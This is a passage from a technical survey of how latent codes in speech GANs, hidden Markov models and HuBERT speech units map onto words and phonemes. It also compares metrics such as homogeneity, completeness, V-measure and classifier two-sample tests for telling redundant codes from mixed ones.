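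The one-to-one approach fails in the ten-word ciwGAN. The code that produced "rag" most often did so 21 times in 100, but it produced "dark" 49 times. Of the ninth code's 100 recordings, 63 fitted no word and 18 were "water", its most common recognisable word. If we pair each code with a different word so that the most recordings match, the ninth code is named "rag", which it produced only once. It would be better to set a minimum share of recordings in advance and leave a code unnamed if no word reaches it.

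### Setting codes beyond their training range

During training, a code variable is either 0 or 1, but the recordings in the tables above came from codes with a 2 in place of the 1. The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš, 2020), which trained a GAN that had only noise variables on English syllables with and without an initial [s]. Some of the variables controlled whether an [s] appeared and how loud it was. They kept doing so when Beguš set them outside the interval used in training, which made their effects easier to find.

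The structure of the generator explains why this can work. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, describe its first layer as a sum with one matrix of weights for each input variable:

$$h = b + \sum_i c_i W_i + \sum_j z_j V_j.$$

$W_i$ and $V_j$ are the weights of code variable $c_i$ and noise variable $z_j$, and $b$ is a constant. If we set $c_i$ to 15 instead of 1, the code's contribution becomes fifteen times as large, but the noise still varies only between −1 and 1. The noise then makes much less difference, so outputs from the same code become more alike.

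Beguš tried this on a fiwGAN with three binary variables and eight words. The table below gives the most common words with the active bits set to 2 and the result with them set to 15, each out of 100 recordings.

| Code | Most common words at 2 | Result at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| [0,0,0] | "greasy" 17, "like" 17 | No change possible |
| [0,0,1] | "carry" 47, "suit" 23 | "carry" 100 |
| [0,1,0] | "like" 36, "water" 32 | "water" 100 |
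| [0,1,1] | "year" 50, "water" 32 | A blend, closer to "like" than "year" |
| [1,0,0] | "greasy" 47, "ask" 19 | "greasy" 93 |
| [1,0,1] | "suit" 46, "carry" 27 | Similar to "suit" 87 |
| [1,1,0] | "ask" 61, "greasy" 22 | "ask" 100 |
| [1,1,1] | "dark" 54, "suit" 19 | "dark" 100 |

Six of the eight codes became almost categorical at a value of 15, and the recordings from each code were nearly identical. The "suit" recordings still had the wrong vowel, pronounced closer to the middle of the mouth than the vowel in "suit".

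The code [0,0,0] had no clear word, and the test can't reveal one because multiplying zero by 15 still gives zero. Beguš suggests that future networks should have one word fewer than they have binary codes, so that no word needs the all-zero code. That left seven usable codes for eight words, and Beguš concludes that [0,1,1] represented both "like" and "year". Multiplied by 5, it produced both words, but multiplied by 10 or 15, it produced a sound that was hard to identify. The network therefore didn't have a one-to-one code, even though it had as many codes as words.

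Beguš takes the test as confirming the names from the regression, but it changed the answer for some codes. At 2, [0,1,1] never produced "like" in 100 recordings. The code that produced "like" most often was [0,1,0], which produced only "water" at 15. The test shows what a code produces when its own weights dominate, which may differ from what it produces when the noise has its usual influence. Two codes that share a word in normal use might produce different words at 15, or the reverse. A claim about how the model behaves in normal use therefore needs a code table made with the values used in training, which even the tables at 2 don't use.

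In a later study, *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously* (2022), Beguš and Zhou set the codes of two new eight-word networks to 3 and paid an outside phonetician to label 1,600 recordings. The best codes were again almost perfect. One code in the ciwGAN produced "greasy" every time, and the best code for "water" produced it 99% of the time in the fiwGAN and 96% in the ciwGAN. These rates depend on the exaggerated value of 3, so they don't show how often the same codes would produce those words when set to 1.

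Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš remove the noise and pass a code's weights $W_i$ directly to the rest of the generator, which produces one recording per code. In a ciwGAN with nine codes and nine words, each of the nine recordings matched a different word. This is a quick way to name the codes because it requires labeling nine recordings rather than hundreds.

However, a single recording can't reveal a mixed code. In the five-word network, the same method would give only one sound for $c_4$, so we wouldn't learn that it produces two words. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš say that their nine-word network matched codes to words about as well as earlier ones, but they don't give a code table. Their results also discuss "beer", "wash" and "dark", which aren't in their list of training words, so it is hard to check which nine words the codes produced.

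### Thousands of codes

The largest network, the 13-bit fiwGAN, has 8,192 codes, too many for anyone to label enough samples from each. Beguš trained it on all of TIMIT (54,378 recordings of about 6,229 words) and examined 70 of the codes, again using the same noise for every code.

Of the 70 codes, 29 mostly produced one clearly recognisable word. Another 27 produced a fairly consistent sequence of sounds that Beguš couldn't match to a word. One of them gave [s], [p] and a vowel in eight recordings out of ten. The other 14 codes were unclear. Beguš was the only annotator this time, and sometimes named a code after the only recognisable word it produced, even if that word wasn't the most frequent output.

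Setting the codes well beyond their training range didn't help, because this network then produced unintelligible sounds. Beguš used values of 1 or 1.1 instead. This makes the results more representative of normal use, but it leaves no easy way to interpret the 41 codes that don't produce a clear word.

Six words appeared more than once. "We", "the", "dirty", "that" and "let" had two codes each, and "is" had three. If all of these codes were among the 29 clear ones, 13 of the 29 shared a word with another code in the sample. Most of the six are common words, as we would expect from the mismatch in frequencies.

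For five of the six words, the codes differed in only one or two bits. The codes for "is" differed in up to six. Two different 13-bit codes picked at random differ in 6.5 bits on average, and only about one pair in 90 differs in one or two. So the codes for the same word were much closer together than we would expect by chance.

One explanation is that a word depends on only some of the bits. Suppose the generator produces "we" whenever the first eleven bits have certain values, whatever the last two are. The last two can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, so "we" has four codes. In general, a word that does not depend on $k$ of the bits has $2^k$ codes. If "is" did not depend on any of the six bits in which its codes differed, it would have at least 64 codes.

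The codes in such a block needn't be exact duplicates, because a bit that the word ignores may still alter the pronunciation.

Beguš didn't test whether whole blocks of codes produce the same word. One could test this directly by starting from a known code for "we", flipping each of the 13 bits in turn while keeping the noise fixed, and labeling the results. Flipping pairs of bits would then show whether bits that can be flipped separately without changing the word can also be flipped together.

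### Estimating how many codes share a word

We can use the repeated words to roughly estimate how much sharing there is in the whole network. This calculation, which Beguš doesn't make, assumes that the 70 codes were a random sample.

Seventy codes form $70 \times 69/2 = 2{,}415$ pairs. The five words with two codes give one matching pair each, and "is" gives three, so eight pairs match. Let $q_w$ be the fraction of all codes that produce word $w$. Two codes picked at random then match with probability

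$$\sum_w q_w^2 \approx \frac{8}{2415} \approx \frac{1}{302}.$$

We would get this probability if the codes were divided equally among about 300 categories, with about 27 codes each. That is equivalent to nearly five bits of each code having no effect on the word. If instead every word had one code and the 1,963 surplus codes went to 1,963 different words, we would expect only 0.14 matching pairs in the sample, rather than eight. If the sample was random, codes shared words far more than the number of surplus codes required.

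The figure of 300 isn't an estimate of how many different words the network can produce. If 5% of the codes produced the same word, the effective number would be below 400 even if every other code produced a unique word.

The estimate is also very uncertain. With only eight matches, the number of effective categories could be anywhere from about 150 to 700 because of sampling error alone. The unclear codes probably make the estimate too high, because we count them as matching nothing. If we use only the 29 clear codes and assume that all eight matches are among them, the estimate falls to about 50.

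The random-sampling assumption could matter more. Beguš doesn't say how the 70 codes were chosen. If they included groups of neighbouring codes, the sample would contain too many matches and the true number of effective categories would be higher than estimated. Beguš also thinks the proportion of codes for a repeated word is probably well below the 2 or 3 in 70 in the sample, because the codes for that word share so many bits. A random sample of a few hundred codes, labelled by two people, would give a much better estimate.

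### Working from real recordings to codes

Beguš and Zhou took a random sample of words rather than codes. They trained a fiwGAN with nine bits, which give 512 codes, on 508 words from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read speech. After they dropped the 78 most common words, each remaining word had between 571 and 5,113 training recordings. They then ran $Q$ on 10,914 real recordings held out of training and noted which code it assigned to each.

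For each of 20 randomly selected words, they found the code that $Q$ assigned to it most often, then checked whether the word was also the most common one among all recordings with that code. Four words passed, five tied with at least one other word or code, and 11 failed. So even counting ties, fewer than half the sampled words had a code that matched in both directions, although there were almost equal numbers of words and codes and the most common words were excluded.

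Some of these failures look like several codes for one word, and others look like mixed codes. The two most common codes for "mister" differed in a single bit. The code 100000001 was most often assigned to "still", but also to "state", "stand", "stood" and "story". Under the strict count, a code one bit away is as wrong as one that differs in all nine bits, so the count may understate how organised the codes are.

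The bits weren't interchangeable either. When the second, third and fifth bits were all 0, 48% of the recordings began with [s], compared with 5% when all three were 1. The other six bits allow 64 codes, which would be enough to distinguish the roughly 54 words in the set that began with [s]. If these three bits carry the initial [s], changing them in a code that produces "still" could remove the word's first sound.

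Beguš and Zhou checked this in the generator by gradually raising the same three bits from 0 to 3 while keeping everything else fixed. In 11 of 20 trials, the recording began with [s] at 0 and lost it as the values rose. $Q$ makes errors, so even if it assigns two codes to recordings of "mister", the generator may not produce "mister" from both. The codes still need to be checked by generating from them.

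### Category information outside the code

A code table averages over the noise, so it can miss noise variables that also affect the category. Chen and Elsner (2023), in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, looked for such variables in ciwGANs trained on English and French syllables. They studied nasality, which distinguishes the end of "ban" from the end of "bad", by moving selected variables between −5 and 5 and labelling the outputs with a classifier.

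In the English network, seven variables were strongly associated with nasal consonants, but only two had a clear effect when changed separately. When Chen and Elsner changed those two together, one of them produced most of the effect. An association in the samples therefore wasn't enough to show that a variable controlled the output.

In the French network, nasal vowels appeared mainly when one variable was positive and another was negative. Both conditions were needed, so neither variable duplicated the other. In another network, trained on English data with equal numbers of nasal and non-nasal endings, nasal consonants tended to appear unless two variables were both negative. Either variable was enough, which is closer to parallel carriers. Moving one variable at a time could miss both patterns, so we would have to try combinations of values to tell them apart.

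Chen and Elsner present these results as evidence against the claim that each variable controls one feature of speech. These findings don't contradict the results for words, because they concern noise variables and nasality rather than one-hot codes and words. But they mean that a clean code table doesn't rule out redundancy elsewhere in the generator.

Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš found signs of it in the layer after the code, where different groups of 64 of the 1,024 channels could each produce a vowel on their own. Ferenc Šegedin (2025), in *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, then trained six-word networks with only eight channels in that layer, and they still produced recognisable speech. Most of the original channels may therefore be unnecessary. But Ferenc Šegedin didn't count the words that each code produced, so we don't know whether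 the smaller layer brought the mapping from codes to words closer to one-to-one.

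## Measuring redundancy without confusing it with error

We can read a table of five codes by eye, but to compare models or summarise hundreds of codes we need a score. Normalised mutual information alone isn't enough, because it can give redundant codes and mixed codes the same score. Some other common scores don't fall when codes are redundant.

### Homogeneity and completeness

Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed two scores for comparing the groups found by a clustering program with known classes. If we treat codes as the groups and categories as the classes, the scores are the two conditional entropies from the code table, rescaled so that 1 is best:

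$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(Y|C)}{H(Y)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(C|Y)}{H(C)}.$$

Homogeneity is 1 when each code produces only one category, and completeness is 1 when each category comes from only one code. If every output had the same code, completeness would be 1 and homogeneity 0. If every output had its own code, homogeneity would be 1 and completeness would usually be poor.

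The V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two. Writing $h$ for homogeneity and $k$ for completeness, the general form is

$$V_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta)\,h\,k}{\beta h + k},$$

where $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to completeness. With the usual $\beta = 1$, the V-measure equals the normalised mutual information with the arithmetic mean as divisor, because $h = I(C;Y)/H(Y)$ and $k = I(C;Y)/H(C)$. For the four-code table with a spare code for "water", the score of 0.86 combines a homogeneity of 1 and a completeness of 0.75. Exchanging the roles of codes and words swaps the two components.

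Beguš's five-word network has a homogeneity of 0.63 and a completeness of 0.67, if we count the unrecognised recordings as a sixth category.

Researchers often use accuracy instead. Many-to-one accuracy is the share of outputs that match their code's name under the majority rule. For one-to-one accuracy, each category can name at most one code, and all outputs from unnamed codes count as errors.

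Accuracy does not depend on how a code's errors are distributed. Suppose a code produces "water" 60% of the time. Its contribution to accuracy is the same whether the other 40% of its outputs are all "oily" or are split equally among four other words. The uncertainty about the word is 0.97 bits in the first case and 1.77 bits in the second, so homogeneity differs between the two cases.

### Why many-to-one accuracy rises with the number of codes

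If $n_{cy}$ is the number of outputs from code $c$ in category $y$, and $N$ is the total number of outputs, many-to-one accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \max_y n_{cy}.$$

Suppose we split one code's outputs between two new codes. Each new code gets its own majority label, which matches at least as many of its outputs as the old label did, so the accuracy can't fall. If we keep splitting until every output has its own code, the accuracy reaches 100%, even if the splits were random.

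In *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, Johnson (2007) compared both accuracies for hidden Markov models with different numbers of hidden states. These models generate text from a sequence of hidden states, which are the codes $C$. Johnson trained them on newspaper text without grammatical labels, then compared the states with parts of speech assigned by hand, which are the categories $Y$. The scores are averages over ten runs.

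| States | Many-to-one accuracy | One-to-one accuracy | $H(Y\mid C)$, bits | $H(C\mid Y)$, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 2.74 | 1.58 |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 2.55 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 2.71 |

As the number of states grew, each state predicted the part of speech better, but each part of speech was spread over more states. Many-to-one accuracy reflects only the improvement. One-to-one accuracy started to fall after 25 states because it counts words in surplus states as errors.

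The choice of measure can also change which training method looks better. Johnson's 50 states were used about equally often, whereas six parts of speech made up over 55% of the words. A second training method, which favoured unequal state frequencies, raised one-to-one accuracy from 0.40 to 0.47 but lowered many-to-one accuracy from 0.62 to 0.50. One-to-one accuracy rose because there was less redundancy ($H(C|Y)$ fell from 2.71 to 1.89 bits), while many-to-one accuracy fell because the states were more mixed ($H(Y|C)$ rose from 1.75 to 2.39 bits).

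The peak in one-to-one accuracy isn't a reliable guide to the right number of codes. In *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010) tried between 1 and 200 clusters on text with 45 parts of speech, and accuracy peaked at only 25 to 30 clusters.

Some of the rise in many-to-one accuracy is real, since more codes can carry more information about the category. The rest comes from choosing each code's label after seeing its outputs. If ten digits are equally common and the codes have no effect on the output, accuracy should be 10%. The expected measured accuracy is instead 100% with one labelled output per code, 55% with two, 27% with ten and about 15% with a hundred.

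Held-out labelling removes this bias. We name the codes using half of the outputs and calculate the accuracy on the other half, where useless codes score 10% on average. But models with more codes still have an advantage. In Christodoulopoulos and colleagues' experiment, held-out accuracy was almost identical to many-to-one accuracy up to 200 clusters, where many-to-one accuracy reached nearly 85%. The two measures differed only in the extreme case of one word per cluster, where held-out accuracy was 0% and many-to-one accuracy was 100%. We should therefore also give both models the same number of codes when we compare two training methods by many-to-one accuracy.

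A shuffled baseline shows what score to expect by chance. We randomly reassign the category labels among the outputs, keeping the number of each label fixed, then recalculate the score and repeat. The baseline can differ from one divided by the number of categories. When Christodoulopoulos and colleagues assigned words to 45 clusters at random, one-to-one accuracy was 2.4%, but many-to-one accuracy was 14% because the most common part of speech became the label for every cluster.

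Entropy scores need a baseline too. In the digit example, useless codes with ten outputs each would appear to have a homogeneity of about 0.23. As Jerdee and colleagues explain, mutual information can't be negative, so random fluctuations always push its average above zero. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the average mutual information over random labelings with the same group sizes.

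### When redundancy and error get the same score

Even with plenty of data, two models can have nearly equal V-measures but differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one model has six equally likely codes, two for each of three categories, and never makes an error. Then $H(Y|C) = 0$, $H(C|Y) = 1$ bit and $H(C) = \log_2 6 \approx 2.585$ bits. A second model has three equally likely codes, one for each category. Each code is correct 94% of the time, and its errors are split evenly between the other two categories. For this model, $H(Y|C)$ and $H(C|Y)$ are both 0.387 bits, and $H(C)$ and $H(Y)$ are both 1.585 bits.

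| Score | Six codes, no errors | Three codes, 94% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | 1 | 0.756 |
| Completeness | 0.613 | 0.756 |
| V-measure | 0.760 | 0.756 |
| Many-to-one accuracy | 100% | 94% |
| One-to-one accuracy | 50% | 94% |

The first model always generates the chosen category and the second fails about one time in seventeen, yet their V-measures are almost the same. One-to-one accuracy even ranks the first model far below the second. We therefore need to report homogeneity and completeness separately.

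Reichart and Rappoport (2009), in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*, object that the V-measure is too generous to solutions with many groups. In their example of 100 items in ten equal classes, putting each item in its own group gives a V-measure of 0.667, while ten groups of ten items, each with seven from one class, get only 0.587. All 30 people they asked preferred the ten groups. Reichart and Rappoport propose dividing the sum of the two conditional entropies by $H(Y)$, so that lower is better. The ten groups then score 0.81 and the single-item groups score 1.

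In our example, their score is 0.63 for the six perfect codes and 0.49 for the three unreliable ones. That ranking may be reasonable for clustering, where too many groups defeat the purpose, but it would be wrong for someone who only needs to produce the right category. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found the V-measure more stable than the alternatives across their range of cluster numbers, and recommended it as the best general-purpose score. Its stability is useful for ranking clusterings of different sizes, but it still combines the two faults.

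Completeness rises with the number of categories even when the redundancy is the same. With two perfect codes per category, it is 0.61 for three categories, 0.77 for ten and 0.91 for a thousand, while $H(C|Y)$ is 1 bit in every case. Rosenberg and Hirschberg say that their scores can be compared across tasks with different numbers of classes, but when comparing redundancy, it helps to report the entropies in bits as well.

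Low completeness doesn't prove redundancy either. The three-code model has no spare codes, but its completeness is 0.756 because its errors also make it uncertain which code produced a category. As a rough check, we can relabel all of a code's outputs with its majority category and recalculate $H(C|Y)$. It stays at 1 bit for the six-code model and drops to zero for the three-code model. For Beguš's five-word network, it drops from 0.77 to 0.4 bits, and the remaining 0.4 comes from the two codes whose most common word is "water". This calculation treats even a badly mixed code as clean, so we still need to measure homogeneity.

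*Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (Sicherman and Adi, 2023) reports that the V-measure rose to a peak and then fell as the number of speech units increased. The same caution applies to this peak, although redundancy is a plausible explanation for the fall.

### Scores for units that are active together

Homogeneity and completeness assume that each output has exactly one code, so they don't work for parallel carriers. For those, we need to know how much each unit reveals about a factor, which is a property such as an object's size.

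Eastwood and Williams introduced a set of scores in 2018 that includes another measure called completeness. We train a regression model to predict each factor from all the units and record how important each unit was to the prediction. Let $p_{ij}$ be unit $i$'s share of the total importance for factor $j$. With $m$ units, the score is

$$\text{completeness}_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{ij}\log_m p_{ij}.$$

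*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) explains that completeness is highest when only one unit helps to predict a factor and lowest when all units are equally important. A companion score, disentanglement, applies the same formula to how one unit's importance is divided among factors. The overall scores are weighted averages. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations, weights completeness by how informative the representation is about each factor and disentanglement by each unit's total importance.

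If two of ten units share a factor equally, its completeness is $1 - \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.70$. With a hundred units, the same pair gives 0.85. The score therefore depends on the number of other units, even if they are unrelated to the factor.

The completeness score also depends on the regression model. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that the choice of regression model strongly affected the scores. Eastwood and Williams used either lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. If two latent dimensions are exact copies, lasso can put all the weight on one and none on the other, giving a completeness of 1, while a random forest will tend to divide the importance between them. A perfect score from lasso therefore doesn't rule out several dimensions carrying the same information.

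The mutual information gap avoids the regression model. For each factor $v$, it takes the two units with the most information about it and calculates

$$\text{MIG}(v) = \frac{I(u_1;v) - I(u_2;v)}{H(v)},$$

where $u_1$ is the more informative unit. *GDLAM* (2026), a study of representations for training robots, describes it as asking whether one unit stands out or several share the credit. If two units are copies, the gap is zero however much they reveal. But it is also zero if no unit reveals anything. As with the V-measure, we need a second number, such as $I(u_1;v)$, to know whether we have found redundancy or failure.

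These scores can lead to different choices of model. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), one model scored highest on Eastwood and Williams's measure, at 0.867, and another scored highest on the mutual information gap, at only 0.169, in tests on images of simple 3D shapes.

### Separating shared from unique information

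Two units with equal information about a category might reveal the same thing or different things. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, tries to distinguish these cases. It divides the information that units $u_1$ and $u_2$ have about $Y$ into a redundant part $R$ that either unit provides, unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ that only one provides, and a synergistic part $S$ that appears only when we know both:

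$$I(Y;u_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(Y;u_2) = R + U_2,$$
$$I(Y;u_1,u_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

If two units both copy a binary category, all of their information about it is redundant. The information is entirely synergistic if the category depends only on whether two random bits agree, because neither bit alone reveals anything about the category.

We can measure the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives only $R - S$, so a value near zero may mean that there is no redundancy or that redundancy and synergy cancel out. Separating them requires a definition of $R$, and none is generally accepted. Williams and Beer's definition gives 1 bit of redundancy when two independent random bits are used to predict the pair they form, although the bits have nothing in common. The number of parts also grows from four for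 two units to 18 for three and 166 for four, so the full method is impractical for large groups.

Even for two units, an information decomposition doesn't capture everything about redundancy. In one of Chen and Elsner's networks, nasal vowels needed two conditions at once, while in another, either of two conditions was enough for a nasal consonant. In an idealised version where each condition holds half the time, one condition gives 0.31 bits about nasality and both give 0.81 bits in either network. The rest of the decomposition also matches, because requiring both conditions for a nasal means that the absence of either prevents one. To tell the networks apart, we need to know which settings produce nasal outputs, and the information totals don't include this.

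### Should each factor have only one unit?

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) separate two properties that people often group together as disentanglement. A representation is modular if each unit carries information about at most one factor, and compact if each factor is carried by as few units as possible. They want modularity but argue that compactness isn't always desirable.

Ridgeway and Mozer's example is an object's orientation. If we store the angle as one number from 0° to 360°, then 359° and 1° are far apart even though the object looks almost the same. No other single number solves this, because any continuous function from a circle to a line gives some pair of different angles the same value. Storing two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, solves the problem because it places angles 2° apart at a distance of 0.035 and opposite angles at a distance of 2. They also argue that allowing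 redundancy may make training easier, since there are more solutions to find.

The two units aren't copies, because the cosine alone can't distinguish $\theta$ from $-\theta$. But if all angles are equally likely, both units carry equal information about the angle, so the mutual information gap is zero, just as for copies. If a regression model assigns them equal importance, their completeness is also the same as for copies. Both scores therefore penalise the second unit, even though removing it would lose information.

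Researchers who prefer one unit per factor have a reasonable case too. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* treats one-to-one correspondence as the ideal and treats predicting a factor from many units as a departure from it. Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*, argue that overlapping units waste capacity. The joint entropy of a set of units equals the sum of their separate entropies only when the units are independent, and is otherwise lower. For example, two copies of a random bit carry 1 bit rather than 2.

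Yavuz and Yanikoglu propose measuring redundancy by the correlations between units. They report that models with low redundancy classify or reconstruct images better on data sets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the capacity argument, but a comparison between models doesn't show that redundancy caused the worse results. The index also couldn't be used to settle the dispute about orientation, since $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ are uncorrelated when all angles are equally likely.

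One compromise treats the cosine and sine as a single two-dimensional unit and requires one such unit per factor. The scoring then has to use the same grouping. *GDLAM* divides its representation into groups but scores each coordinate separately, so a group that used several coordinates for one factor could get a low mutual information gap even if no other group carried that factor.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such scores on artificial representations whose structure they knew exactly. They consider a score faulty if it changes merely because a representation uses more units for the same factors, which is close to Ridgeway and Mozer's position. Much of their paper concerns the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with one unit and averages the correlations, much as one-to-one accuracy pairs each category with one code. When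 they encoded each factor as a sine and cosine, this score was about 0.85, although the factors could be recovered perfectly. With ten units per factor, it fell to about 0.65.

Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score stayed near 1 in the same test because each unit still encoded only one factor. But on representations in which every unit mixed several factors, the score wrongly rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. A larger representation can therefore appear to have fewer mixed units than it has.

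When the extra units were rescaled copies, the mean correlation coefficient, the disentanglement score and $R^2$ (the share of each factor's variance that a regression explains) all stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues count this as a success, but it also means none of the three can detect the copies. Of the 62 papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2025, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient, nine used $R^2$, two used Eastwood and Williams's scores and none used the mutual information gap. Most published scores in that field are therefore little help in identifying parallel carriers.

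Joshi and colleagues also recommend scoring random numbers with the same number of units and samples, for the same reason we shuffle labels in a code table. With one unit for every two samples, random numbers had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.83. Their tests didn't cover discrete factors or Eastwood and Williams's completeness score, so we don't know how large these errors would be for words or digits.

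## Testing whether codes for one category are interchangeable

A code table can't show whether two codes are exact duplicates or variants, so we have to test the outputs. We can swap one code for the other, train a classifier to guess which code produced an output, compare the contexts in which the codes occur, or merge the codes and see what we lose.

Much of the evidence comes from discrete speech units. A speech model such as HuBERT trains on unlabelled recordings by predicting masked stretches. It converts each 20-millisecond frame of speech into a vector. K-means then groups the vectors into a fixed number of clusters, and each frame's unit is the index of its cluster. A vocoder, a network that generates audio, can turn a sequence of units back into speech. We can therefore treat the units as latent codes, with phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, as the output categories. English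 has about 40 phonemes, so when there are hundreds of units, many units must share a phoneme with others.

Sicherman and Adi compared HuBERT's units with phonemes and with speakers, using the V-measure (the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness) as a percentage.

| Number of units | 50 | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure for phonemes | 42.49 | 45.48 | 46.64 | 43.32 |
| V-measure for speakers | 0.73 | 1.41 | 1.95 | 5.15 |

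They attribute the fall in the phoneme score to redundancy. If the units are equally common and the phonemes have an entropy of 5 bits, the units' mutual information with the phonemes rose from about 2.9 bits at 200 units to 3.5 bits at 2,000. The score still fell because the entropy of the units rose much more, by 3.3 bits. Some of the additional entropy concerns the speaker, since the speaker score kept rising. So at least some of the units that share a phoneme are probably within-category variants.

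### Swapping one code for another

In a GAN, we can generate a recording from $c_1$, change the code to $c_2$ while keeping the noise fixed, and compare the two recordings. If every pair is identical, the codes are exact duplicates. But exact duplicates can also fail this test, because the definition only requires them to produce the same distribution of outputs. Two codes could produce the same range of pronunciations but match them to different noise values, and then nearly every pair would differ. We therefore need to compare the two sets of recordings as a whole, as well as pair by pair. Checking only that the word is still "water" would miss a change in pronunciation.

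Speech units come in sequences, which makes swaps harder to interpret. A vocoder processes neighbouring units together, so it may produce the right sound from the neighbours even after we replace the unit between them. A swap can also create a sequence that never occurred in training, and any damage to the output may then come from the unusual sequence rather than from a difference between the units.

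In a related experiment, Sicherman and Adi replaced the neural vocoder with a table of audio clips, one for each HuBERT unit. Each clip was the first one they found for that unit while going through the recordings in random order. They then rebuilt the recordings from these clips, transcribed the results and measured the percentage of wrong characters. In other variants, the choice of clip also depended on the unit's duration or on the units before and after it.

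| What determines the clip | 50 units | 100 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 58.42 | 57.49 | 19.88 |
| Unit and duration | 47.24 | 26.55 | 15.56 |
| Unit and neighbours | 14.96 | 6.26 | 4.69 |
| Unit, neighbours and duration | 10.31 | 5.24 | 4.25 |
| Neural vocoder instead of clips | 7.31 | 4.39 | 4.10 |

When the table had no matching clip, Sicherman and Adi used the original audio. This can't explain the improvement from adding neighbours, because at most 1.5% of the combinations of unit and neighbours were missing.

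Sicherman and Adi suggest that the importance of context may explain the redundancy, because the same phoneme may get different units in different contexts. But if each unit already specified its context, one clip per unit would be enough. Adding neighbours improves the results, which shows that a single unit covers different sounds in different contexts. This is variation within a unit rather than redundancy between units.

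The change from 50 to 200 units supports their explanation better. With one clip per unit, the error fell from 58% to 20%, so the extra units captured differences that matter for recognising words. Some of these may be differences between phonemes that shared a unit when there were only 50. The exact figures also depend on which clips came first.

### Training a classifier to tell the codes apart

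If we use a classifier to compare two codes, we don't have to choose in advance which differences to test for. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. We label the outputs of one code 0 and those of the other 1, shuffle them, and set some aside for testing. We then train a classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on the test outputs. If the codes are exact duplicates, the expected accuracy is 50%, and we can use the binomial distribution to calculate how likely a given result would be by chance.

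The probability of detecting a real difference is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of test outputs, $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ is the classifier's true accuracy, $\alpha$ is the significance level and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose we have 100 recordings from each code, as in Beguš's five-word network, and use half of the 200 for testing. At the 5% level, we would almost certainly detect a difference with a classifier that is right 70% of the time. With one that is right 55% of the time, the chance is only about 26%, and we would need about 620 test recordings to raise it to 80%.

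A classifier may also be too simple to find the difference. Suppose one code's fast recordings of "water" are high-pitched and its slow ones low-pitched, while the other code has the opposite pattern. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression on speed and pitch will give both features a weight of zero, and its accuracy will stay near 50%. A small neural network could separate the codes perfectly, though Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that more flexible classifiers need more training data, which leaves less for testing.

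If a classifier fails to separate two codes, that is weak evidence that they are interchangeable unless the same classifier can detect a small difference that we know is there. For example, we could slightly raise the pitch of half the recordings from one code and check that the classifier separates them from the other half. We should also split one code's recordings in half at random and confirm that the accuracy stays near 50%.

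*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two weaknesses of testing by a classifier's accuracy. We can't use the outputs used to train the classifier in the final test, and counting only right and wrong answers makes the test less sensitive.

In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) address both problems. They rotate which part of the data they use for testing, and use the classifier's scores instead of its right and wrong answers. Their measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random output from the second code gets a higher score than one from the first. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the codes, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

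With enough outputs, even a trivial difference between two codes becomes statistically significant, so Chen and Lei test whether the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. They measure the difference between two distributions as the AUC of the best possible classifier minus 0.5. This value always lies between a quarter and half of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two codes give to the same set of outputs. If the best AUC is 0.55, for example, the total variation distance is between 0.1 and 0.2. Chen and Lei developed the test to check a classifier's predicted probabilities, but the measure works for any two distributions.

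Apart from sampling error, a classifier we train can't outperform the best possible one. We can therefore show that two codes differ by more than the tolerance, but not that they differ by less.

For k-means units, the test has a trivial answer if we apply it to the recordings they came from. The speech model and the clustering together determine each frame's unit, so a classifier that copied both would always be right, and no two units can be exact duplicates by this test. It is more useful to ask whether speech generated from the two units differs, or whether the difference matters for a purpose such as recognising words.

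### Comparing the contexts of the codes

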